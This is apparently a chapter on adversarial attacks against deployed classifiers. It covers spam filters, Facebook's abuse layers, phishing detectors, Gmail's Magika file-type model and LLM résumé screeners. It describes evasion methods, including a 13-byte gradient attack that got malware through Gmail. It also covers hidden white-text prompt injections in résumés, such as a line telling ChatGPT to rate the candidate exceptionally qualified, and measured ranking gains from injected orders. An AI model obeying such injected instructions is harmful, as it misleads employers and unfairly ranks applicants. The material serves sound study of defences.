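A message that barely passes as legitimate because it contains a few innocent-looking words now becomes suspicious, since a rational spammer would have written it that way. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same because honest senders have no reason to disguise their messages.

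Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

| What the spammer does | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
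| Adds words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words to messages, the ordinary filter failed completely, while the adversary-aware filter did about as well as the ordinary one had done with no attack. The adversary-aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages: none in most tests, compared with two for the ordinary filter. Because the spammer now disguised nearly all spam, undisguised messages that looked a little like spam were more likely to be legitimate.

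These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, nobody has tampered with the training data, and the spammer knows the ordinary filter completely and believes it is still running. The figure of 93 therefore applies to an owner who is exactly one move ahead of an adversary they understand perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They studied how an adversary could learn enough about a filter to attack it, and found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which include simple word-scoring filters like this one.

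When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds between a spammer and a filter, the two sides never settled. The spammer added the most innocent words to messages, and the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent because they appeared in so much spam. The spammer then switched to other words, the original ones disappeared from spam, and the next filter treated them as innocent again. The owner's results swung back and forth between two levels. The adversary-aware filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but anticipating the spammer did not stop the cycle. The simulation also limited the spammer to adding words, whereas real spammers can invent new kinds of disguise, and Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to step in.

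### Misspelled words

Spammers disguised words by misspelling them. *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching* (Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, 2006) lists the 25 most common ways of writing "Viagra" in a public collection of email, including "Vi@gra", "Viaggra" and "V1AAGRRA". The collection contained hundreds of others. A filter that treats each spelling as a separate word has to learn them one at a time, and most are too rare to learn from. Spammers can also run two words together, which makes the number of possible "words" grow with the square of the dictionary's size.

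Sculley and colleagues borrowed a method biologists use to compare genes that have gained, lost or swapped a few letters. Their filter breaks text into short overlapping sequences of characters. In sequences of three, "viagra" becomes via, iag, agr and gra, while "viagrra" becomes via, iag, agr, grr and rra. A word-based filter would treat the two as unrelated, but they share three of these sequences. The filter also records each sequence with one character removed, so that some matches survive a substituted or inserted letter. A linear classifier then learns which sequences indicate spam, and updates as new labels arrive.

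The filter came second overall in the 2006 spam contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an American series of evaluations. It did especially well on Chinese email, but so did many of its competitors. Sculley and colleagues warn that this test set may have been flawed, and they could not explain the filter's weaker results on two private collections. The approach was still in use at the next year's contest, when *Relaxed Online SVMs* reported that sequences of exactly four characters consistently gave the best results on spam.

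This defence was reactive, since it answered an attack already in use, but it also covered misspellings that no spammer had used yet, because it dealt with the method rather than a list of examples. It also exploited a limit on the spammer's action space. Barreno and colleagues point out that a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less, and a spelling that shares no short sequence with the original is hard for a customer to read.

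The contest also measured the effect of giving filters the correct labels late. The organisers measured error as the chance that a filter ranks a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. For one version of the filter, delayed feedback raised this error from 0.060 to 0.211 per cent on public English email and from 0.390 to 0.836 per cent on one of the private collections. Delay hurts any filter that depends on retraining, and a live service often has to wait for users to report what it missed.

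### Facebook's four layers

An owner who improves the text classifier is still relying on one component. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, described how an adversary has to get past three other layers of Facebook's system before reaching the content classifier. Their example is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link, which Facebook prohibits.

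The automation layer checks whether a program is carrying out the action. It is the most general of the four layers because it applies to reading as well as posting, and to visitors with or without an account. Scripts and bots constantly access Facebook, and this layer can stop many of them before the system has to examine what they are trying to post.

The access layer concerns whether a person obtained permission to act by legitimate means. Posting requires an account, and most abuse comes from fake accounts or real ones that criminals have taken over. Spammers can also gain access with a fake advertiser account or a stolen access token, a digital key that lets software act for a user.

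Next, the activity layer checks whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's. It can measure whom the account contacts, what mix of actions it takes and how quickly. Spammers find it hard to look normal because they have to post so much. Most people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses don't buy any, so a single post earns almost nothing. A patient spammer who imitated a real user and posted rarely might get past this layer. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this risk because the effort would cost more than the few posts could earn, so few spammers would bother.

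Only the application layer checks whether the content itself breaks the rules, for example by containing nudity, hate speech or an offer to sell guns. In this layer, Facebook uses the kind of deep-learning models that researchers usually attack. If the earlier layers have worked, most remaining violations are small in scale and come from real users. The content classifier's typical adversary is then an ordinary person who wants to post something forbidden and may have much less technical skill than a professional spammer.

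A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Each layer may contain several models as well as hand-written rules, and the layers share information. If the access layer flags an account as possibly fake, the activity layer may allow it fewer posts. A separate component then determines the response, which might be to ban the user, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or take no action yet. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times, which makes this an invisible system for the spammer.

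Layered filters seriously hinder attacks that rely on repeated queries, in which the attacker changes the input slightly, looks at the answer, keeps the changes that help and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. The automation layer blocks rapid repetition. Slower attackers also have trouble, because the answer no longer depends on the content alone. Suppose an edit to an image raises its chance of passing the content classifier from 10 to 50 per cent. With direct access to the classifier, a spammer could detect the improvement at the usual statistical standards by submitting each version fewer than 20 times. If the other layers block 90 per cent of the spammer's posts whatever they contain, the chances of success fall to 1 and 5 per cent. The same comparison then takes nearly 300 posts of each version, which gives the activity layer plenty of evidence about the account.

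To filter spam, Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Google keeps secret, according to Bursztein. Bursztein advises classifier owners to give little feedback, delay it as long as possible and limit how often anyone can test the system. Limits on testing encourage adversaries to collect more accounts and internet addresses, so testing remains possible but costs them money. Bursztein considers such limits a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and addresses.

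### What phishing pages looked like in July 2022

Systems with many components can still fail against simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures to find out whether criminals use the gradient-based methods that dominate research. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company that detects phishing websites.

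The company's detector uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of genuine sites and look for login forms. It produces a confidence score, blocks or allows the clear cases automatically, and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. To find out how the detector classified their page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

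The researchers considered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two researchers independently examined screenshots of the uncertain pages to judge whether each could be an adversarial example, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The detector had marked the pages they set aside as uncertain for other reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background that its training data did not include.

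The 100 pages used 11 tactics, which fall into five broad types. The counts add up to 147 because many pages combined several.

| Type of tactic | Count |
|---|---|
| Blurring, cropping, stretching or masking the logo or other parts of the page | 57 |
| Restyling the company's name or showing a different logo | 37 |
| Leaving out the company's name or logo | 29 |
| Adding duplicate forms, grids of images or background patterns | 18 |
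| Disguising words related to logging in, as in "Passwrd" | 6 |

Many of these tactics prevent software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades. A cruder tactic, found on six pages, is to omit both the logo and the company name. This gives the detector less to compare but also makes the page less convincing to a victim.

Apruzzese and colleagues cannot prove how the phishers made the pages. A blurred logo looks much the same whether an optimisation program produced it or someone guessed that blurring would help. Forensic methods might one day distinguish the two, but for now the only way to be certain would be to ask the phisher. The group concluded that gradients were unlikely because a criminal who can get results by cropping a picture has little reason to compute anything. They have published all 100 screenshots, so others can check their judgement.

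The sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain. A page that used a sophisticated method so well that the detector confidently passed it would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tactics are common and confuse a commercial product, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. Also, not all 100 pages had evaded the whole system, because human analysts still had to look at them.

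### Counting queries and counting days

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 contest let Apruzzese and colleagues compare that measure with the time people spent. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code of each so that it looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. They could submit pages as often as they liked, and each detector returned a phishing probability. A score below 0.1 counted as a success. If teams had the same number of successes, the one that had used fewer queries ranked higher. A public leaderboard showed everyone's progress throughout the 42-day contest.

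Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | First submission on day 31, finished on day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated submissions between days 17 and 42 |

The winners' attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant's, but it may have taken far more human time. Two people over 42 days make 84 person-days, seven times the 12 days that the third-placed contestant needed alone. The ratio is only a rough guide because it is based on elapsed days, and nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked. The fourth team used by far the most queries but probably needed little human effort once its program was running.

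The leaderboard also influenced the query counts. After day 12 everyone knew that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, later wrote that they had first thought of copying the detectors' behaviour, but dropped the idea when they saw the leader's low count, because copying takes many queries. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead, and all nine pages in their first large submission, seven hours after the runner-up finished, succeeded. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of the winners' account because the dates do not quite fit, but still conclude that the two lower scores would probably not have happened without the early result of 608.

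A low query count can therefore mean that an attack took little effort, or that experts spent weeks avoiding queries because the rules penalised them. Adversaries save whichever resource the owner makes hard to use. At Facebook, 9,982 rapid queries would run into the automation layer, so the fourth team's approach would fail there even though it was probably the least work. Against a detector that anyone can query freely, the same approach might be the most attractive of the four. Owners who use published query counts need to consider how difficult queries would be on their own system and how much skilled labour the attack needed.

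A 2020 contest on malicious software tested a proactive defence against this kind of querying. Entrants first built detectors, and attackers then tried to get 50 harmful programs past them. The winning defence, which included a component for detecting attackers who were adapting to its answers, stopped 77 per cent of the programs submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 past every detector, including that one, by repackaging them in a simple and well-known way. The designers had correctly predicted that attackers would query the system, but an attacker who knew the field well could succeed without a sophisticated search.

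### What generative AI has changed

All of this evidence dates from before language models were widely available, and they now write a large share of spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study that the email-security company carried out with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, using messages sent between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers had no record of whether a person or an AI wrote each message, so they assumed that people had written everything sent before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They could then treat any older message that their AI detector flagged as a false alarm, which gave them an error rate for interpreting the later results. By April 2025, the detector attributed 51 per cent of spam to AI.

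The share was much lower for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) reports it as 14 per cent, based on data from a single source and from English-speaking countries. The figures exclude messages that Barracuda failed to detect. They are now more than a year and a half old, and both shares were still rising when the study ended.

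The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails, by removing spelling and grammar mistakes, "rather than altering attack strategies". The researchers also found signs that spammers were using AI to produce several versions of the same message. This matters for the repeated game even if the strategy is old, because in the model of Dalvi and colleagues the cost of altering each word determines which disguises are worth using. A language model can rewrite a whole message for very little, so a spammer can afford many more changes. It also provides some of the variety that Berlin considered expensive to build.

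Phishers could also write to each victim individually. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used each participant's email address to search the web for personal information, then generated a tailored message from what they found. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the experiment had 7,741 participants and compared generic with personalised emails, written by people or by AI. Personalised AI emails received 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones, though the study's summary describes the rate as "almost" tripled. The advantage was similar whether people or AI had written the generic emails, so it came from the personal details rather than more fluent writing.

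Personalising a message cost about $0.03. Whether that pays depends on how often people click and how much each click earns. If 5 per cent of recipients click on a generic email, personalisation adds 7 clicks per 100 messages, at about 43 cents each. A thief seeking bank passwords would pay that. If only one recipient in a thousand clicks on the generic email, each additional click costs about $21, which is too much for most sellers of counterfeit sunglasses.

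Few phishers seem to have started tailoring their emails closely to their targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 6,000 real phishing emails from a widely used reporting service, dating from September 2023 onward. A group of language models classified 3,937 of them as spear phishing (phishing aimed at particular targets) and agreed with human judges on 99 per cent of a sample of 200. These real emails scored 8.6 per cent on personalisation, while emails generated for the study from people's social media scored over 90 per cent. Some of the real emails may also have been written by AI, which makes the gap more striking. However, the service contains only emails that somebody recognised and reported, and a well-tailored email is probably less likely to be reported.

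Easy personalisation affects some defences more than others. A filter that looks for many copies of similar text has less evidence when every message is different, and clumsy language is no longer a reliable warning. Facebook's automation, access and activity layers do not depend on how well a post is written, and a spammer with perfect prose still needs accounts and has to reach many people. Easy personalisation most weakens the assumption that patient, low-volume abuse is rare. Apruzzese and colleagues could make that assumption in 2022 because imitating a normal user took so much human effort, but software can now do more of that work.

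## Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail's attachment scanner relies partly on Magika, a Google program that identifies a file's type, such as PDF, spreadsheet or JavaScript code. If Magika misidentifies a file in a text editor, the programmer sees code in the wrong colours, but in Gmail the same mistake can send a malicious file to a scanner that was not designed to catch it.

### From labelling files to guarding email

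A file's extension (the ".pdf" in "invoice.pdf") is an unreliable guide to its type, because anyone can remove or change it. For about fifty years, programs have instead looked inside files for patterns that experts describe in handwritten rules. The rules work well for formats that begin with a fixed marker but poorly for plain text. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard Unix tool recognises one short line of JavaScript only when there are no spaces around the equals sign.

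Magika uses a neural network instead of handwritten rules. It reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file and estimates the probability of each file type. If no specific type is probable enough, it returns a generic label such as "unknown". Because it reads only 1,536 bytes per file, large files take hardly any longer than small ones. In bulk use, it takes about six milliseconds per file on a single processor.

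The first version of Magika covered 113 file types. Fratantonio and colleagues trained it on 24 million files from the code-sharing site GitHub and from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and tested it on 1.2 million others. They used the F1 score, which falls if a tool misses files of a given type or applies that type's label to other files. Magika averaged 99 per cent, 12 points more than the best existing tool did on the types that tool supported. The gain was 22 points for text formats but only 4 for binary ones, and several older tools scored 100 per cent on PDFs.

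Gmail uses an attachment's file type to enforce rules, such as a ban on executable programs, even when the sender has disguised the file. It also uses the type to decide which specialised malware scanners should examine the file, since running all of them on every attachment would take too much computation. Google's *Magika* (2024), the announcement of the classifier's public release, reports results from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, which together handle hundreds of billions of files a week. Magika was 50 per cent more accurate than Google's earlier handwritten rules, and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3 per cent. It also let Google send 11 per cent more files to its specialised document scanners.

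The increase in scanning is easier to interpret than the 50 per cent figure, because Google did not publish the accuracy rates behind that figure. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends scanners for Microsoft Office malware several million files a day that older methods would not have sent. Gmail gets this benefit even if some attackers can fool the model, so an owner has to weigh Magika's weaknesses against it.

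Magika's 99 per cent score is a reasonable guide to how it handles ordinary attachments, but a poor guide to how it handles the deceptive ones that Gmail most needs to catch. Fratantonio and colleagues excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus program had flagged, because malicious files are more likely to disguise their type. This kept the labels reliable, but it also removed many of the files whose makers had a reason to mislead a classifier.

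Magika's developers warn in their paper that attackers could use the public model to find small changes that cause a wrong label, and that making the model resilient would take significant work. In July 2024, before the paper came out, the GitHub user lebr0nli (2024) reported a working Linux program file that Magika identified as an image with complete confidence, in *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples*. A maintainer replied that a newer model labelled the file correctly, but that making Magika completely immune to attack was "likely an impossible task".

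### An adversary with the production model

Gmail examines attachments in three stages. A quick scan first looks for signatures of known malware. Magika and some older file-type tools then select one or more specialised scanners, which examine the file more closely. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, considered an adversary who wants to email a malicious file through this system. Getting malware past a good PDF scanner is laborious, but an adversary who can get the file's type misidentified may avoid that scanner.

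Nasr and colleagues' threat model starts with finished malware, written without any attempt to avoid detection. Someone then alters the file to get it through. Designing the malware and its disguise together might be easier in theory, but they consider the two-step version more realistic because the steps require different skills. They also assume the malware is new, so the signature scan will not recognise it.

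The adversary has full knowledge of Magika, including every parameter, because anyone could download the model. Only about 4 per cent of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues reported that outsiders had enough access for an attack that requires such knowledge. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the public version, and confirmed it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results. The adversary has only limited knowledge of the other components. For example, the researchers had to infer from Gmail's behaviour that it also used file extensions to choose a scanner.

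The altered file must still open as the intended type and do its damage, but it doesn't have to look like the original, which makes it hard to say how large a change is. Limiting the number of altered pixels in a photograph has some justification, because a person decides what the picture shows and may notice if it looks strange. Nobody inspects an attachment's bytes like this. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still works, and altering 100 bytes is not necessarily more conspicuous than altering ten. For instance, the text in a web page's hidden comments can change completely without affecting what a visitor sees.

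Nasr and colleagues nevertheless count changed bytes, because a small number shows that the model is fragile and because the count lets them compare defences on a common scale. They acknowledge that the count does not fully capture an attacker's effort. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file, so a real adversary would seldom need to stop at 13 or even 50.

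### Thirteen bytes and one delivered PDF

The researchers first attacked Magika without requiring the altered files to still work. They took ten files of each of the 113 types and used gradients to choose which bytes to change, adapting a method that others had developed for attacking language models. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika mislabel 90 per cent of the files.

The researchers then required each file to remain valid, and tested seven formats in which attackers often send malware, including PDF, Word, Excel and JavaScript. The attack now had to change 13 bytes to succeed on 90 per cent of files, and with enough changes it succeeded on all of them. Thirteen bytes make up 0.8 per cent of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, though they are a tiny part of a file several megabytes long. As a share of what the model reads, the change is similar in size to those used in attacks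 on other kinds of model.

The 90 per cent figure refers to wrong labels from Magika, not to malware that reached an inbox. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues chose one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed. They altered it to mislead both Magika and the older file-type tools, and Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu Linux.

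This worked only because the researchers had removed the ".pdf" extension. When a file keeps that extension, Gmail appears to send it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's label. A file without an extension may not open on the recipient's computer, and some people will be less willing to open it. The researchers do not report whether Gmail would have blocked the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged. That comparison would have shown how much the altered bytes contributed. The test shows that a file altered this way can get through, but one file is not enough to estimate a success rate for the whole system.

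### A defence that depends on a secret

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, rather than immune to small changes. Keeping the production model private was an obvious first step, but an attacker can train a substitute on similar files and find changes that fool it, which may also fool the original. To test this, the researchers trained new versions of Magika with different random starting values. Files with ten bytes changed to fool one version fooled another 35 per cent of the time. When the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled them all, the success rate approached that of an attack on the production model.

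Changing the network's design or secretly reading different parts of the file made the attack harder, but an attacker with enough computing power could overcome both defences. The classifier can plausibly read from only a limited number of places in a file, so an attacker can train substitute models that cover many of them. In the researchers' test, this raised the success rate above 90 per cent.

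They also tried adversarial training, the method behind the 2018 image defence by Madry and colleagues, in which the model learns from attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against up to 15 reduced it to below 90. If the smaller loss carried over to Gmail's traffic, two billion more files in every 100 billion would be mislabelled. That is a large increase in errors for limited protection, because attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

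The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them, using a secret key and part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Google trains its private model on bytes scrambled with that key, so the model learns to recognise file types in scrambled form. An attacker who knows exactly how the method works still cannot build a close copy of the model without the key. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, because the owner has to protect only a short key rather than the whole design. Even the shortest AES keys have 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many for an attacker to train a substitute model for each.

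The defence uses only one round of AES, rather than the usual ten or more, because full encryption would destroy the patterns that distinguish file types. One round is much too weak to protect a private message, but here it only has to make the private model respond differently from an attacker's substitutes. The model kept most of its accuracy with one round, but additional rounds reduced it significantly. The single round adds less than a microsecond of processing per file.

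The main results are as follows.

| What the adversary has | Bytes changed | Share of files mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| The production model, with no need for the file to work | 5 | 90% |
| The production model, with the file still valid | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute trained with different random values | 10 | 35% |
| Many substitutes for the defended model, but not its key | 50 | 20% |

The fall from 90 to 20 per cent combines the effects of a different, defended model and an adversary who knows less about it. The adversary in the last row is well resourced, with 512 substitute models trained using different keys. Someone with the real model and its key could still fool it, so the defence protects Gmail only while the key stays secret.

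The defended model is also vulnerable to attackers who can query it. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking it directly succeeded more often than using substitute models, and they acknowledge that a large trial-and-error search could defeat it. Anyone with two Gmail accounts can send files from one to the other and see what arrives, as the researchers did. However, the result reflects Gmail's whole system, not the classifier alone, and Gmail can limit or suspend accounts that send many suspicious files. Even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them, so the 20 per cent figure is not an upper limit for an adversary who can change far more than 50 bytes.

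### What the attack proves

Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a real setting in which an adversary should use gradients. But Gilmer and colleagues had doubts about such settings, and Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks on phishing pages.

Conditions were unusually favourable for a gradient attack because the adversary could download the production model, no person would look at the altered bytes, and misleading a small network made it possible to avoid a much stronger scanner. These conditions make Gmail a good counterexample to any claim that gradient methods are never the best choice. It is less clear that they were the best choice even here, because the researchers did not compare the time or money that different attacks would need. They acknowledge in an appendix that an attacker could also try random changes and keep the most successful, without calculating a gradient.

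Criminals also have other ways to confuse file-type tools. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched security reports for malicious use of polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats. A polyglot might open as a picture in one program and run as code in another. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they found 15 attacks that used polyglots and collected 30 samples. None of the attacks required machine learning. The attackers included Lazarus, a well-known North Korean group.

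Koch and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that combined an image with a Java program. They suspect but cannot prove that the products identified only the image and never examined the code. Koch and colleagues did not test Magika, but its developers acknowledge that it returns only one type per file and that polyglots make accurate detection harder. A talk at the security conference hack.lu (2025) described a 2020 case in which attackers attached a malicious Java program to a genuine Windows installer. Magika sometimes identified the combined file as Java and sometimes as an installer.

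Attackers already use polyglots against other systems to try to exploit file-type identification, and they can do so without the skills that the Gmail attack required. Polyglots may not work against Gmail, which combines several methods of identifying files. An owner who defended only against gradient-based attacks would leave the simpler method of using polyglots available.

The Gmail study's ten researchers had permission from the Gmail team, sent malware only to themselves and worked with Google to deploy the defence before publishing. Seven of them had also helped to write the Magika paper. They report no search of past attachments for signs of similar attacks, so their work can't show whether criminals or anyone else had already used gradients this way.

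### Whether to publish a production model

Publishing Magika gave attackers an exact copy of a component that Gmail depended on. Nasr and colleagues say this made their attack easier. They argue that publication also lets outsiders study a real system and develop better defences, and they hope their work will encourage more open releases.

Their own attack supports this argument only modestly, because as Google employees they could presumably have studied the production model without a public release. The GitHub report of July 2024 is better evidence, since its author found a weakness from outside Google and told the developers about it. Apart from any effect on Gmail's security, the release also lets other organisations use a more accurate tool without building their own.

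Keeping the model secret would not, on its own, have helped as much as it seems, because attackers can use a substitute model instead. Nasr and colleagues propose a compromise in which the owner publishes one model and runs another with a secret key. They argue that the public model then gives an attacker no advantage, although attacks designed on unrelated models might still work. They have released the defence code but not the attack code, which universities can request.

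The compromise reduces one benefit of publication, because outsiders who test the public model learn less about Gmail's weaknesses once Gmail runs a different one. The compromise also does not automatically protect other users of Magika, who include VirusTotal and the malware-tracking service abuse.ch. An organisation that relies on the public model for security is still exposed to an adversary with full knowledge. To get the same protection as Gmail, it would have to train a private model with its own key, which requires a large collection of files. Google has not released the study's training data, though it has promised to help collect similar data.

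Magika has changed since the attack, but mostly in ways unrelated to it. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published that November, describes a faster program that recognises more than 200 file types and has over a million downloads a month. The announcement mentions neither the attack nor the defence. The updates listed in Google's *Releases* (2026) up to February 2026 deal with compatibility and packaging. Nasr and colleagues tested the older model, which recognised 113 types, so their byte counts may not apply to the current one.

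Google's *Magika* project page still lists Gmail among the services that use the program to route files. It also calls Magika "not an official Google project" and disclaims any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose.

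## Résumé screening

An employer that receives hundreds of applications for one job may buy software to rank them, mainly to save recruiters' time. The employer is both owner and customer, and the applicants supply the inputs. Every applicant wants a high rank, and some will try to get a higher one than their qualifications merit.

### From keyword search to language models

Employers store and search applications in databases called applicant tracking systems. Older systems sorted a résumé's text into fields, such as skills and education, and searched for words from the job description. Applicants could improve their chances by guessing those words, and some hid extra ones in white text that software would read but people would not see. College Recruiter's *The new arms race* (2025) reports that people still ask whether to paste the whole job description into a résumé in white text.

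A language model can match different phrases for the same skill and assess a résumé as a whole. It also follows instructions, so applicants can try prompt injection. The New York Times' *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who found a line telling ChatGPT to report that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. The line was in white, and Taylor saw it only because he had turned all the text black.

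An applicant has to match hidden keywords to the job, but can put the same instruction in every application without knowing what the employer wants. Keywords are still useful, however. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains that current systems typically still sort a résumé into fields and often match keywords as a preliminary filter.

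### The applicant's threat model

The applicant starts with their own résumé and wants it to get a better rating. They have full control of the file, including any text that does not show on the page, but the visible page has to look normal because a recruiter may open it. The applicant cannot change the employer's software or the instructions given to the model.

Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know automated screening is common but do not know which system an employer uses, and cannot query it. An applicant can usually apply for a vacancy only once. The reply may come weeks later, if at all, and depends on the other applicants and the recruiters as well as the software. The system is therefore invisible to the applicant. Applicants could practise on a public chatbot, much as Gmail's attackers could train a substitute model, but the employer's system would probably have different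 instructions and process files differently.

It is hard to tell whether a trick works without feedback. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* quotes a Reddit user who heard nothing for three months, then got three interviews after adding hidden prompts. Experts told The Independent that such prompts usually don't work. The Reddit user cannot know how the same applications would have done without the prompts. Any count by recruiters would leave out the hidden text they didn't notice.

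### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues measured how common hidden text is in two sets of résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. One set contained 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025. The other contained 113,405 from several employers' applicant tracking systems, from July 2019 to December 2025.

The researchers built two detectors. The rule-based detector looks for text that a reader could not see, such as text that is tiny or matches the background, and then uses a language model to judge whether each passage is a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The image-comparison detector uses a model to compare a picture of each page with the text extracted from the file and identify what is missing from the picture. To estimate the detectors' accuracy, the researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples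 by hand.

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate from these checks that the rule-based detector is correct for 86.1 per cent of the résumés it flags, and the image-comparison detector for 92.7 per cent. Most of the rule-based detector's false alarms were design elements or leftovers from templates and file conversion. The researchers used the rule-based detector for the full study because it was much cheaper.

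It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent of the total. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. If 14 per cent of all the flags were false alarms, the true figure would be closer to 0.9 per cent. But finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés does not rule out a miss rate of 1 or 2 per cent, and even 1 per cent would nearly double the total.

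The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 10 per cent of the résumés it scans with AI, a much higher rate, according to Built In. Part of the gap may come from harmless hidden text. In the hireEZ data, the rules alone flagged roughly 2 per cent of résumés, and the language model dismissed about half of them. The large remaining difference could reflect different applicants or a looser definition.

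Zhang and colleagues state in their summary that the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but their data show a rise followed by a fall. In the longer-running set, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, reached about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the newer set, the share fell from around 1.5 to 1.0 per cent, but the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because total applications grew faster than the share fell. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

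Over 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords or other professional content, most often lists of skills, rather than instructions. Zhang and colleagues count both as prompt injection. If only instructions count, the rate was about one in 900 résumés in the newer set and one in 2,500 in the older. In Duke University's account of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026), Kingery therefore misleadingly writes that at least 1 per cent of résumés contained hidden instructions.

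The instructions were all in plain language. The researchers found none of the strange character strings that optimisation programs produce in laboratory attacks, which is consistent with the findings on phishing pages. However, their detector might have misclassified some such strings as conversion errors, and it did not search for visible strings.

No type of applicant stands out. In the newer set, the rate was 1.26 per cent among people with master's degrees and 1.07 per cent among those with bachelor's degrees. It was 1.29 per cent in Asia, 1.23 in Europe and 1.01 in North America. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest. People with doctorates had a rate of only 0.56 per cent, but that represents seven résumés. Technology workers supplied the most cases because so many of them applied, and their rate was close to average.

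The study covers one company's data, and that company now uses both detectors in its products. The data don't include who got an interview, so the study cannot show whether hidden text helped anyone.

### When an inserted sentence helps

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, with and without an added sentence in one résumé. The sentence either praised the applicant or ordered the model to rate them above everyone else. In some pools all ten applicants had five years' experience, while in others half had five years and half had ten. The table shows how many places the applicant with the added sentence rose on average.

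| Applicant and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others, praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal to the others, order | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| More experienced half, praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| More experienced half, order | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced half, praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced half, order | 6.5 | 2.6 |

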